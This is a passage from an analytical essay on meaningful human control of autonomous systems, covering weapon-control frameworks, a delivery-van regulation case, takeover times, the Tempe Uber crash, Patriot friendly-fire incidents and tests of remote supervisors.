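*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) fills that gap with a scheme written for weapons. It reports on a project that the International Committee of the Red Cross ran with SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies conflict and arms control. At a 2019 workshop, the project's experts examined fictional but realistic weapons on land, at sea and in the air. A person who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, where or when. The experts set out to solve this problem, which requires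 control measures that reduce the uncertainty or make up for it.

The scheme has three types of measure. The first limits the weapon itself: what kinds of target it may attack, how far it may travel, how long it may run, how much damage it can do and when it must shut itself down. The second controls the weapon's surroundings, for example by declaring an exclusion zone at sea or putting up barriers and warning signs on land. The third is supervision by people who have the power to intervene.

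People apply these measures at different times. An engineer can design a weapon so that it can be confined to an area, a commander can set the area for a particular attack, and an operator can switch the weapon off if civilians enter. Firlej and Taeihagh's single category of design control does not distinguish between these measures. The commander may know the battlefield but not the machine, while the engineer knows only the machine.

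When one type of measure is weak, the others must be stronger. A ship's crew can't judge each missile in a large attack, so the ship's defensive system needs strict limits on what it may shoot at and where. If an enemy can jam a drone's radio link, the operator may lose the ability to supervise it mid-mission, so the drone needs a narrow list of targets and a reliable way to shut itself down. For a bridge, however, limits on the weapon's target list are not enough, because a bridge is a lawful target only in some circumstances, and a sensor can't identify those from the bridge's shape.

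Boulanin and colleagues conclude that most situations will require all three types of control together. They see a narrow exception for weapons that attack only objects, where the other limits give the user enough certainty that no protected people or objects are at risk. Their conclusion doesn't automatically apply to civilian machines, because it rests partly on the law of war, which requires people to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Operating a delivery van never involves that decision, so a van has less need of a supervisor's moral judgment than a weapon does. But the van's operator has less control over its surroundings, because a city can't clear pedestrians from its streets the way a navy can clear civilian ships from an exclusion zone.

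### Tracking and tracing

Both schemes list measures but don't explain what makes a set of measures amount to meaningful human control, which is control that is effective and informed rather than a formality. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, looked for the answer in the philosophy of moral responsibility.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions. On this theory, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees good reason to help someone in the street but can't leave the house fails the first condition, and a person who acts after brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and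 turn the two conditions into requirements for the whole arrangement of people and machines.

Their first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. A system can test well without meeting this condition. They cite an image classifier that separated photos of wolves from photos of huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. To check for tracking, a tester has to change a relevant fact and see whether the output changes, then change an irrelevant one and see whether the output stays the same. A van that detected pedestrians mainly by the crossings they stand on might pass most road tests and still miss a child between parked cars.

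The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to see that others can rightly hold them responsible for it. The same person has to meet both parts. For example, programmers may know a weapon's weaknesses but think its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Each then meets only one part of the condition, and nobody is in a position to prevent a mistake.

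Neither condition requires anyone to act while the machine is running. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that an automated car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful human control if planners gave it a separate lane. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking, which mainly concerns how well the machine's behaviour follows the controller's reasons, with classic control theory, which concerns the causal link between a controller and a machine.

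For a safety regulator, the account has two weaknesses. First, meaningful control does not guarantee good conduct, because a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions. Second, as Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, the relevant reasons, weighed against each other, don't always favour a single action by the machine, which is a problem for both tracking and tracing. A van that has to unload might have equally good reasons to block a bus lane or a cycle lane. An inspector could not fault either choice unless the city had a rule about it.

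Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tries to turn the philosophy into a working method. Calvert derives nine principles from research on weapons, driving and healthcare, and uses them to map everyone who influences a system. The machine and its user are at the centre, with remote supervisors close by, designers and trainers further out, and regulators and society furthest away. The analyst asks what each party can control, what each knows, and how each can improve the system after it goes into service. A software update by the maker and a change to the operators' training both count as control from a distance.

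The map helps regulators find people they might overlook, such as whoever decides when all the vans receive new software, but it is less useful for checking the machines. Calvert acknowledges that tracking is harder to capture than tracing, because someone has to define and validate the relevant reasons separately for each system. An inspector can ask to see an operator's training record, but the framework has no comparable test of whether a van responds to the right features of the road.

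Calvert also discusses the engineer Mary Cummings's proposal to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". Cummings argues that people make mistakes when they work with automation, and that regulators should certify a machine to do a task alone where it does the task better. Calvert replies that certification is already part of human control, because the certifier is a human with a role in the system. This reply broadens the concept a great deal. If an official who never sees a machine in operation helps to control it, then almost every approved product is under human control.

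### Is a limit set in advance human control?

Suppose one officer confines a weapon to an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes and lets it attack only warships. Another officer has a veto button, but the weapon attacks faster than anyone can follow. The first officer has far more influence over who gets hurt, even though only the second has live controls. This is the best argument for counting advance limits as control, because the same test applies to both officers, namely how much each affects the outcome.

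Ordinary ideas of responsibility support the view that control can be exercised in advance. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car at the moment of the crash, but is still to blame because of the earlier decision to drink. The legal scholar Mark Roorda has argued that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures can keep autonomous weapons under control with nobody involved at the moment of attack, since they will send the weapons only where they expect them to behave as intended. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a controller need not be close to the action in time or space. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a commander may not be able to judge everything that affects how such a weapon will behave.

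Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, holds that a person must decide on each individual attack shortly before it happens. An argument for this view is that a limit set in advance reflects what people knew when they set it. The soldiers whose presence made a building a target may leave, or a family may move in. The people who set the limit do not learn of the change, and a machine that detects it will respond only in ways its designers foresaw.

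Amoroso and Tamburrini call advance limits of this kind "boxed autonomy" and say they are not usually enough. One of their examples is the British Brimstone missile, which can search for targets by itself inside an area that an operator has marked out. The missile chooses what to hit within that area, so no person has chosen the specific target. An earlier version that worked only in this way was unusable under the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

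But Amoroso and Tamburrini also allow for advance limits so tight that the operator effectively chooses the target. If someone fires a salvo of missiles at one particular line of tanks, the missiles may divide the tanks among themselves, but the person who fired them has clearly chosen the targets. The two sides therefore agree that some advance limits are good enough, and their dispute is over how tight the limits must be.

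How much control a limit set in advance provides depends largely on how long the assumptions behind it stay true. Suppose a limit assumes that no civilians will enter the area, and there is a 5% chance in any given hour that some will. Over ten minutes the chance is a little under 1%. Over nine hours, which is how long the Israeli Harpy NG can circle in search of enemy radars, it rises to about 37%. The limit would therefore provide much weaker control over the Harpy NG than over a weapon that operates for ten minutes, even if the officers setting the limits were equally careful.

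The word "control" is best reserved for limits that someone sets for a particular operation, knowing the conditions, and can tighten or withdraw. A factory setting that applies to every machine everywhere is better called safe design. Safe design is no less valuable, and in a van's brakes it will save more lives than any supervisor. If a law requires "human control" without defining it, one company could answer with a test certificate, and another could hire someone to hold a button that works too slowly to matter. A law can avoid both outcomes by specifying the limits it requires and the powers people must have during operation, and by stating whether one may replace the other.

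The points above apply to rules meant to prevent injuries. When a rule is meant to ensure that a human hears someone's case, a limit set in advance can't replace that human.

### Five questions for choosing a form

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose using if-then rules to choose the form of human control over a weapon. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part names the human role. If a system only defends against objects such as incoming shells, and its surroundings are sufficiently orderly, a supervisor with a veto is enough. By default, unless an exception has been agreed, a person must choose the target, either alone or from a list that a program suggests. Civilian regulators can use the same method, but they need a different default, because a car should not have to wait for a person's approval before it brakes. They can fill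 in the "if" part by asking five questions about each function.

The choice starts with how much time there is between the first sign of trouble and the harm, because a short interval can rule out direct control. If harm arrives before a person can understand the situation and act, neither approval at that moment nor a veto will prevent it, and only limits set in advance can. The time people need should be tested with the staff who will do the job.

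If there is enough time, the form of control should then depend on whether the harm can be undone. A person should approve an action that could kill or maim before the system takes it. Where a mistake is easy to reverse, the system can act first and people can review a sample of its decisions later, which leaves them more time for the serious ones. Many harms can be only partly undone. For example, a benefits agency can refund money it took by mistake, but the refund may arrive after the claimant has lost their home. Small mistakes can also add up to serious harm when a system handles many cases.

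Limits set in advance work better when events are predictable. Designers can write good limits for a warehouse whose layout they know, but not for every odd event on a public street, where a person's judgment is more useful if there is time to use it. No form of control in the typology makes a function safe when its setting is unpredictable, the possible harm is grave and there is no time to intervene. The regulator then has to restrict the operating domain until events become predictable, change the surroundings, or refuse permission.

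When staff work remotely, the regulator also has to consider how reliable the link is and what happens when it drops. A system that needs approval will wait, while a supervised one will carry on with nobody watching unless its designers have made it stop. A remotely driven vehicle will have nobody steering it. An unreliable link is therefore tolerable for approvals, worse for supervision and worst for remote driving.

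Finally, the choice depends on what happens if someone switches the system off. A stop button is a simple and powerful control for a machine that is harmless when still. It is much less useful for a ship's missile defence during an attack, or for a drone above a crowd. Such systems can't safely wait for approval either, because an unanswered request has the same effect as switching them off. They need a safe fallback that works without people, or a second operator who can take over if the first doesn't respond.

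### The vans, function by function

The five questions give different answers for different parts of a delivery van's work.

| Function | Time to prevent harm | Can anyone undo the harm? | Suitable form of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a pedestrian | A second or two | No | Limits in advance: tested sensors and brakes, and a speed cap |
| Ordinary driving | Usually seconds | Not after a serious crash | Limits in advance, plus supervision with the power to order a stop |
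| Going round a fallen tree | Minutes, because the van is standing still | Not if it hits someone | Approval by the remote centre |
| Choosing streets and hours | Hours | Yes, until the van sets out | Limits that a person sets each day |
| Opening the parcel compartment | Seconds | Usually, with a refund | None during operation; staff review complaints |
| Installing new software | Days | Only partly, by restoring the old version | Approval, with a trial on two vans first |

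Approval suits the fallen tree because the van has already stopped and its designers may not have foreseen the scene. But the person at the centre approves only the plan. The van must still brake by itself if a cyclist appears while it is moving round the tree, so a single manoeuvre needs approval for the plan and limits set in advance for the braking. If the link drops before the answer comes, the van stays where it is, which is a nuisance on most streets and dangerous on a railway crossing. No remote worker can be sure of fixing that in time, so the city should require that a van never enter a crossing unless there is room on the far side.

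The company might prefer to let its staff steer a stuck van remotely from the centre. EU law forbids this for fully automated vehicles, and a city outside the EU should at least restrict it, because commands take time to reach the van. With a delay of half a second between the camera and the wheels, a van travels about 7 metres at 50 km/h before a command takes effect, compared with 70 centimetres at 5 km/h. If the city allows remote driving, it should limit it to walking pace, and the van should stop by itself as soon as the link fails.

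Advance limits come closest to real control in the daily choice of streets. A dispatcher who knows the city can keep the vans away from a school at the start and end of the school day, or from a street hosting a market, and can change the map at noon if a water main bursts. The company could not have built that knowledge into the vans at the factory. The city can also change the surroundings, for instance by marking loading bays so that vans can stop without blocking buses or bicycles. Separate lanes would make the traffic even more predictable, but taking the space from everyone else would be hard to justify for 20 vans.

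The company should control software updates strictly, even if they are routine, because a bad update puts the same fault in all 20 vans at once, while a remote worker's mistake usually affects only one. Someone with the authority to refuse an update should approve each one, and should see how it performs on two vans before it reaches the rest.

Another problem with supervision is that all the vans depend on the same centre. If it loses power and the vans stop at once in their lanes, up to 20 of them could block traffic around the city, perhaps in the way of an ambulance. If they drive on as normal, nobody can order them to stop. The licence should require each van to drive to the nearest place where it can park without blocking traffic, and to stay there until a person at the centre releases it.

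## Testing whether a person can exercise the control: time, attention and workload

The city wants staff at its remote centre to approve a plan when a van gets stuck, and to order a stop when a van drives badly. Staff can do this only if they notice the problem, understand it and act before harm occurs. Psychologists and accident investigators have gathered a great deal of evidence that people can do so in some tasks but fail badly in others.

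### Why capable people fail at watching machines

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, yet still ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The person keeps only the work that the engineers could not automate, which is often the hardest part.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. The US Army ran into this problem with Patriot, an air-defence system that can fire automatically. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, recalls a general asking how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic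 to expect sustained vigilance from anyone who monitors an automated system.

People who rarely do a task by hand gradually get worse at it, and conditions are likely to be unusual when they have to take over. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Simulators help, but Hawley warns that it is difficult to train people for the extreme situations in which they have to intervene.

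*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. More accurate machines can make this bias worse. According to a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is understandable, since someone who finds one mistake in a thousand outputs has good reason to feel that checking is a waste of time.

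Finally, an alert and skilled person may lack information or time, like the helmsmen of the USS John McCain, whose screens showed in tiny type which station was steering. Shorter shifts improve attention and practice improves skill, but neither helps someone who can't see what the machine is doing.

### How long a takeover takes

Most of the evidence on takeover times comes from cars. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers take back control from an automated car. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) reused their data, with 519 average times and 18 variables that might affect them, such as the driver's age and the type of alert. The average across studies is 2.72 seconds, according to the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), but the averages in individual studies range from 0.69 to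 19.79 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster in urgent situations and when the alert included a sound or a vibration. They responded more slowly when they were holding a phone or looking away from the road. They were also faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Laboratory times may therefore be too short, because volunteers in takeover studies, unlike commuters, expect a takeover. The 2025 review adds that times from real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, where much of this research takes place.

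An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton in which drivers who were in no danger took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. At 120 km/h, a car covers 91 metres in the average time of 2.72 seconds and 857 metres in 25.7 seconds. The slowest drivers might have been faster in an emergency, so the longest time doesn't show that they would have crashed. But a rule that gives every driver ten seconds has to work for slow drivers too, and a regulator can't tell from an average whether it does. Eriksson and Stanton therefore argued that researchers should report the full spread of times.

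Speed is also a poor measure of how well a driver takes over. A driver can grab the wheel within a second and steer into the next lane without checking it. Experiments by Kathrin Zeeb and colleagues showed that takeover quality depends on the driver's understanding of the situation as well as reaction speed. A test that measures only the time until the driver touches the wheel would not assess that understanding.

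### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes with one operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. This timeline comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

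| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drove at about 71 km/h | Looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian about 107 metres ahead, but classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and discarded her earlier positions at each change | Kept looking down |
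| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, but did not expect her to enter its path | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in its lane, and planned to steer round her | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised the emergency, but held back its braking for one second and gave no alert | Kept looking down |
| About 1 | Still held back its braking | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown | Watched the road |
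| 0.02 | Gave up control | Turned the wheel |
| 0 | Hit the pedestrian at about 63 km/h | Braked 0.7 seconds later |

Uber had programmed the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. It relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the car didn't alert her until a fifth of a second before the crash.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to begin responding and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The lower figure applies if the operator first noticed the pedestrian when the car left a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact. She would then have had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds, which is less than the average takeover time in the driving studies. Uber required its operators to keep their hands and feet hovering over the controls, which should make them quicker than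 drivers who are reading or resting, but the plan still left little margin for an operator who was doing the job properly.

The operator of the Uber car had a television show streaming on her phone, and she spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down. On her first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch where the crash later happened. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and criticised Uber for having no effective defence against such complacency. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

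Uber had also switched off the Volvo's tested, factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two radars might interfere with each other. It relied on the human operator instead, without properly testing that safeguard. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse, but it would not have been distracted by television, as the operator was.

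### When stepping in worked

On the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, Uber's system sounded an alert because it was about to disengage, and the operator took control three seconds later. She could take over normally when alerted, but in the emergency the alert came far too late.

Another Uber operator avoided an oncoming vehicle without any alert. When it crossed into the test car's lane, the operator took over and steered away, hitting a parked car instead. The hazard was obvious, and the operator didn't need to know how the software had interpreted it. In Tempe, the operator would have had to see the pedestrian and realise that the car wasn't going to brake for her.

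The NTSB mentions this rescue only because it was one of 37 crashes and incidents that Uber recorded while its cars were driving themselves. If the operator had also avoided the parked car, Uber would probably not have recorded the incident. Lists of accidents therefore make human supervision look worse than it is, because they include the failures and leave out most of the successes. A fair assessment needs a record of every intervention and an estimate of what the machine would have done without it.

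### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

A person who approves a machine's proposals faces a different problem from a driver, because the machine has already suggested an answer. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries respond to such suggestions. They used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

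In most rounds, the participants gave a first answer and then received a recommendation, which they could accept or ignore. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the instructions described that source as either extensively tested or still being tested. Right and wrong recommendations came in random order. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. A short introductory course could therefore make an overseer more likely to rely too much on AI.

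Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the original sample who were no older than 25 and had been to university. Their main analysis covered the easier rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. These rates understate the risk of following wrong advice because they include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated that 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the public would follow the AI when its advice was wrong, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

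Rejecting correct advice was much more common, and both groups did so in about 45% of the rounds in the main analysis. The public had little reason for such confidence, since they had identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than chance. Kahn and colleagues show that this mistake can also kill, citing the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification. If an employer only tells staff to distrust the machine, they may accept less wrong advice but reject more correct advice.

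The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the matched public sample hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. This suggests that overseers with some training can use honest information about a machine's reliability. But the cadets were also better at the task, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public, so their training may not explain the whole difference. The experiment also did not test what happens when a machine raises no alarm and the person has to notice the problem alone, as in Tempe. It took a median of 12 minutes, too short to show how attention changes over a shift.

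### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, even though people were supposed to be able to prevent both shootings.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in March. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the computer used very broad criteria based on missiles from around the world, which the Tornado's descent happened to match. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery also lacked one set of the codes it needed to query friendly aircraft.

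The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, much longer than the seconds available in Tempe, but they had little to base a decision on. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery and could not see the wider airspace. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. They followed the rules and fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

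After that, according to Hawley, commanders tried to add a human check by keeping the batteries in automatic mode but their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In April, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order made them fire. A missile flew towards the nonexistent target, and its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18.

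The official US account attributes more of the error to the operators. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported the military's conclusion that crews at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight. His explanation, which is more useful to anyone designing a control, is that the commanders had added a second check but gave the same switch two meanings, and under pressure the officer forgot or didn't know which one applied.

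"Trust the system" was poor advice because enemy missiles were rare compared with friendly flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Patriot also fired on two friendly aircraft, which made up 18% of its 11 engagements but only one in every 20,500 sorties. When real threats are that rare, a large share of even a very accurate system's alarms will be false, and the crew needs to know that share to decide how much to trust an alarm.

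The Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control. That would have helped in Iraq, but Hawley notes that a large missile attack could overwhelm crews who insist on checking everything. More time doesn't guarantee a good decision. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes how a US Navy ship shot down one of the Navy's own jets while defending against Houthi missiles. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

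### Whether a person and a machine do better together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments with 370 measured effects. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, or just under a quarter of the typical spread of scores within a group. Lawmakers often assume that the combination will outperform both.

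People and AI together did better than either alone when the people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the people. This is probably because someone who is good at a task can tell which of the machine's suggestions to reject, while someone who is worse than the machine mostly can't. Combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions, which is discouraging for oversight because overseers mostly make decisions.

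Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, and the comparison with AI alone rests on 171 of the 1,955 effects, but it suggests that a regulator should give people a part of the work they do well rather than have them check everything.

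These averages do not settle whether a person is a useful safeguard. Picking the better performer after seeing the scores makes the benchmark slightly too hard to beat, because luck partly determines who scores higher. More importantly, we may learn little about rare disasters from an experiment that measures average performance. But anyone who defends a supervisor on that ground should have to show that the supervisor would prevent the disaster.

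In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed the research behind such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the protection that the policies are meant to ensure, and that the policies also do harm by giving agencies a false sense of security about flawed algorithms. Green would require an agency to present evidence that its proposed oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. The West Point results suggest that Green's conclusion is too pessimistic for some trained people doing some tasks, but they strengthen the case for requiring evidence, since nobody could have known how the cadets would do without testing them.

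### One supervisor for twenty vans

Simple arithmetic can provide some of that evidence for the city's delivery vans. If one supervisor receives 20 requests an hour and each takes an average of 90 seconds, the supervisor is busy half the time. Requests arrive at random, so some will still come in while the supervisor is dealing with another van.

The standard queueing model assumes random arrivals and service times that follow an exponential distribution, meaning many short requests and a few long ones. Let λ be the number of requests per hour (20), and μ the number that one supervisor could handle per hour (40). The share of time that the supervisor is busy, ρ, and the mean wait before the supervisor starts on a request, W₁, are:

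ρ = λ / μ = 20 / 40 = 0.5

W₁ = ρ / (μ − λ) = 0.5 / 20 hours = 90 seconds

A van that kept driving at 50 km/h for 90 seconds would cover 1,250 metres. Half of all requests get an immediate answer, but the other half wait three minutes on average, and about one request in eleven waits longer than five minutes.

With two supervisors, a van waits only if both are busy. Write a for λ / μ, which is still 0.5, and r for the share of time that each supervisor is busy, which falls to 0.25. The chance that both are busy, C, and the new mean wait, W₂, are:

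C = [a² / (2(1 − r))] / [1 + a + a² / (2(1 − r))] = 0.167 / 1.667 = 0.1

W₂ = C / (2μ − λ) = 0.1 / 60 hours = 6 seconds

Adding a second supervisor cuts the mean wait by more than 90% and helps the centre cope on days when snow or roadworks produce more requests.

| Requests per hour | Mean wait with one supervisor | Mean wait with two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 30 | 4.5 minutes | 15 seconds |
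| 40 | Grows without limit | 30 seconds |

The model is only approximate. If every request took exactly 90 seconds, the mean wait for one supervisor would fall to 45 seconds, but a moving van would still travel 625 metres in that time. The model also assumes that vans need help independently of one another, which is a more serious weakness. If a faulty update stops all 20 at once, the last van waits more than 28 minutes with one supervisor and more than 13 minutes with two.

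The wait is also only part of the delay. A remote supervisor can prevent a harm only if

waiting + noticing + deciding + link delay + stopping < time until the harm

If a child runs into the road, the supervisor has only a second or two to act, and would use that up just looking at the right screen, even without a queue. Adding supervisors therefore cannot enable remote control to stop a moving van from hitting a pedestrian, or to prevent any other collision that develops within seconds. But a van that has stopped somewhere safe can wait 90 seconds for approval with no harm except the delay.

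Supervision of ordinary driving is weaker than it seemed when the city chose its forms of control. A single supervisor who spends half of each hour on requests has 30 minutes left to watch 20 vans, or 90 seconds for each. If the supervisor watches one van at a time, each van goes unwatched for 97.5% of the hour. Two supervisors could between them watch each van for four and a half minutes an hour. The power to order a stop is still useful for trouble that builds up slowly, such as a flood or a software fault that spreads through the fleet, but the vans will have to alert a supervisor to it.

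The company may object that two supervisors would each be idle three quarters of the time. Idle people do lose concentration, but sharing one busy supervisor among more vans would lengthen the queue. The centre could give its staff other work they can drop immediately, such as reviewing recorded trips, and the city could then measure whether this slows their answers.

### A test with a pass mark

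The arithmetic shows how long a van waits for a supervisor, but the city needs a test to find out whether the supervisor then makes a good decision. The test should use the company's ordinary staff, screens and shifts. The city should set the pass marks before anyone sees a result, because a company that has already invested in a control centre will find reasons to accept whatever score its staff achieve.

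The test should begin with surprise drills. Staff who know a drill is coming will be as alert as the volunteers in a takeover study. Some drills should take place in the last hour of a night shift. Others should present situations that the training didn't cover, since Hawley reports that Patriot crews still make the old mistakes when a test departs from the script. To keep the public safe, the centre can run drills on recorded or simulated camera footage, or with vans on a closed track.

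In each drill, the city should measure the time from the first sign of trouble to a correct decision, including any time in the queue. The pass mark should apply to slow responses as well as typical ones. For stopped vans, it could require that 95% of requests get a correct answer within five minutes. A single supervisor would miss that limit for about 19% of requests under the queueing model's assumptions, even if every answer were correct, while two would miss it for about 4%. The company could therefore learn before hiring anyone that one supervisor is too few.

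The city should plant errors among the real requests, because response times won't show whether a supervisor is checking requests or just approving them all immediately. One such error could be a proposed route that would make a van hit a cyclist visible only on the rear camera. The software must block these plans from reaching a real van, even if the supervisor approves them. Planted errors must also be rare, because a test full of errors would make the staff look better than they are. In a laboratory study of visual search by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did.

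To be 95% confident that supervisors miss fewer than one planted error in 20, the city would need to see them catch 59 in a row, because someone who misses exactly one in 20 has only a 4.8% chance of doing that (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). If the vans run for 16 hours a day and only one request in a hundred contains a planted error, collecting 59 takes just under three weeks. The city should also count how many good plans the supervisors reject, since a person who refuses everything would catch every error. It should record what each van would have done without an answer, to check whether the supervisors' decisions are better than the van's.

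A pass should expire when the company adds vans, cuts staff or installs a major software update. Even an update that makes the vans more reliable should require a new test, because supervisors who see fewer mistakes may stop looking for them.

If the supervisors fail, the city should first look at the job they were given. The changes Uber made after the Tempe crash are a reasonable place to start. Uber put a second operator back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed cameras that alert operators when they look away from the road for several seconds. The van company could also add staff, improve its screens or run fewer vans. If the supervisors still can't pass, the city should stop counting their approval as a safeguard and impose a lower speed cap or a smaller operating domain.

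## Writing the duties for road vehicles: driver, remote operator and company

Once the city knows what its staff can do, it has to write legal duties based on that. Each duty must state who has to act, what triggers it, how long the person has, and what the vehicle does if nobody responds. The city can draw on several models from road law, which differ most on the last of these.

### Four American approaches

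Firlej and Taeihagh found four approaches in the state laws they read. Some states, including New Jersey, New Hampshire and Montana, did not address whether an automated car needed a driver. Illinois, Connecticut and Washington, D.C. required a licensed person in the driver's seat, ready to take control, and an override that worked at any time. California allowed empty cars if a remote operator monitored them. Florida, Michigan, Tennessee, Arizona and Georgia did not require a driver in the car. States that allowed empty cars usually required the car to be able to reach a safe fallback by itself.

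None of the three places that required a driver specified which tasks the driver had to perform, or when, so someone could comply just by sitting in the right seat with a valid licence. No state set a minimum "vision test" to check that the cars could recognise pedestrians and signs, although states routinely test the eyesight of human drivers.

California's regulation required the remote operator to monitor the car and be able to talk to its passengers, but made the ability to drive or stop the car remotely optional. This was looser than the rule Firlej and Taeihagh describe, in which remote operators take over the controls if needed.

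California has since rewritten its rules. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the state's motor vehicle department proposed to define an autonomous vehicle as one that can operate without a person's control or monitoring, or is "designed with the goal" of doing so. Whether a car counted as an autonomous test vehicle would not depend on whether someone on board was monitoring it. Under this definition, Uber could not argue, as it did in 2016, that its cars needed no permit because someone was watching them. After a public hearing in June 2025, the department made further changes, which are explained in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, and it finalised the rules in 2026.

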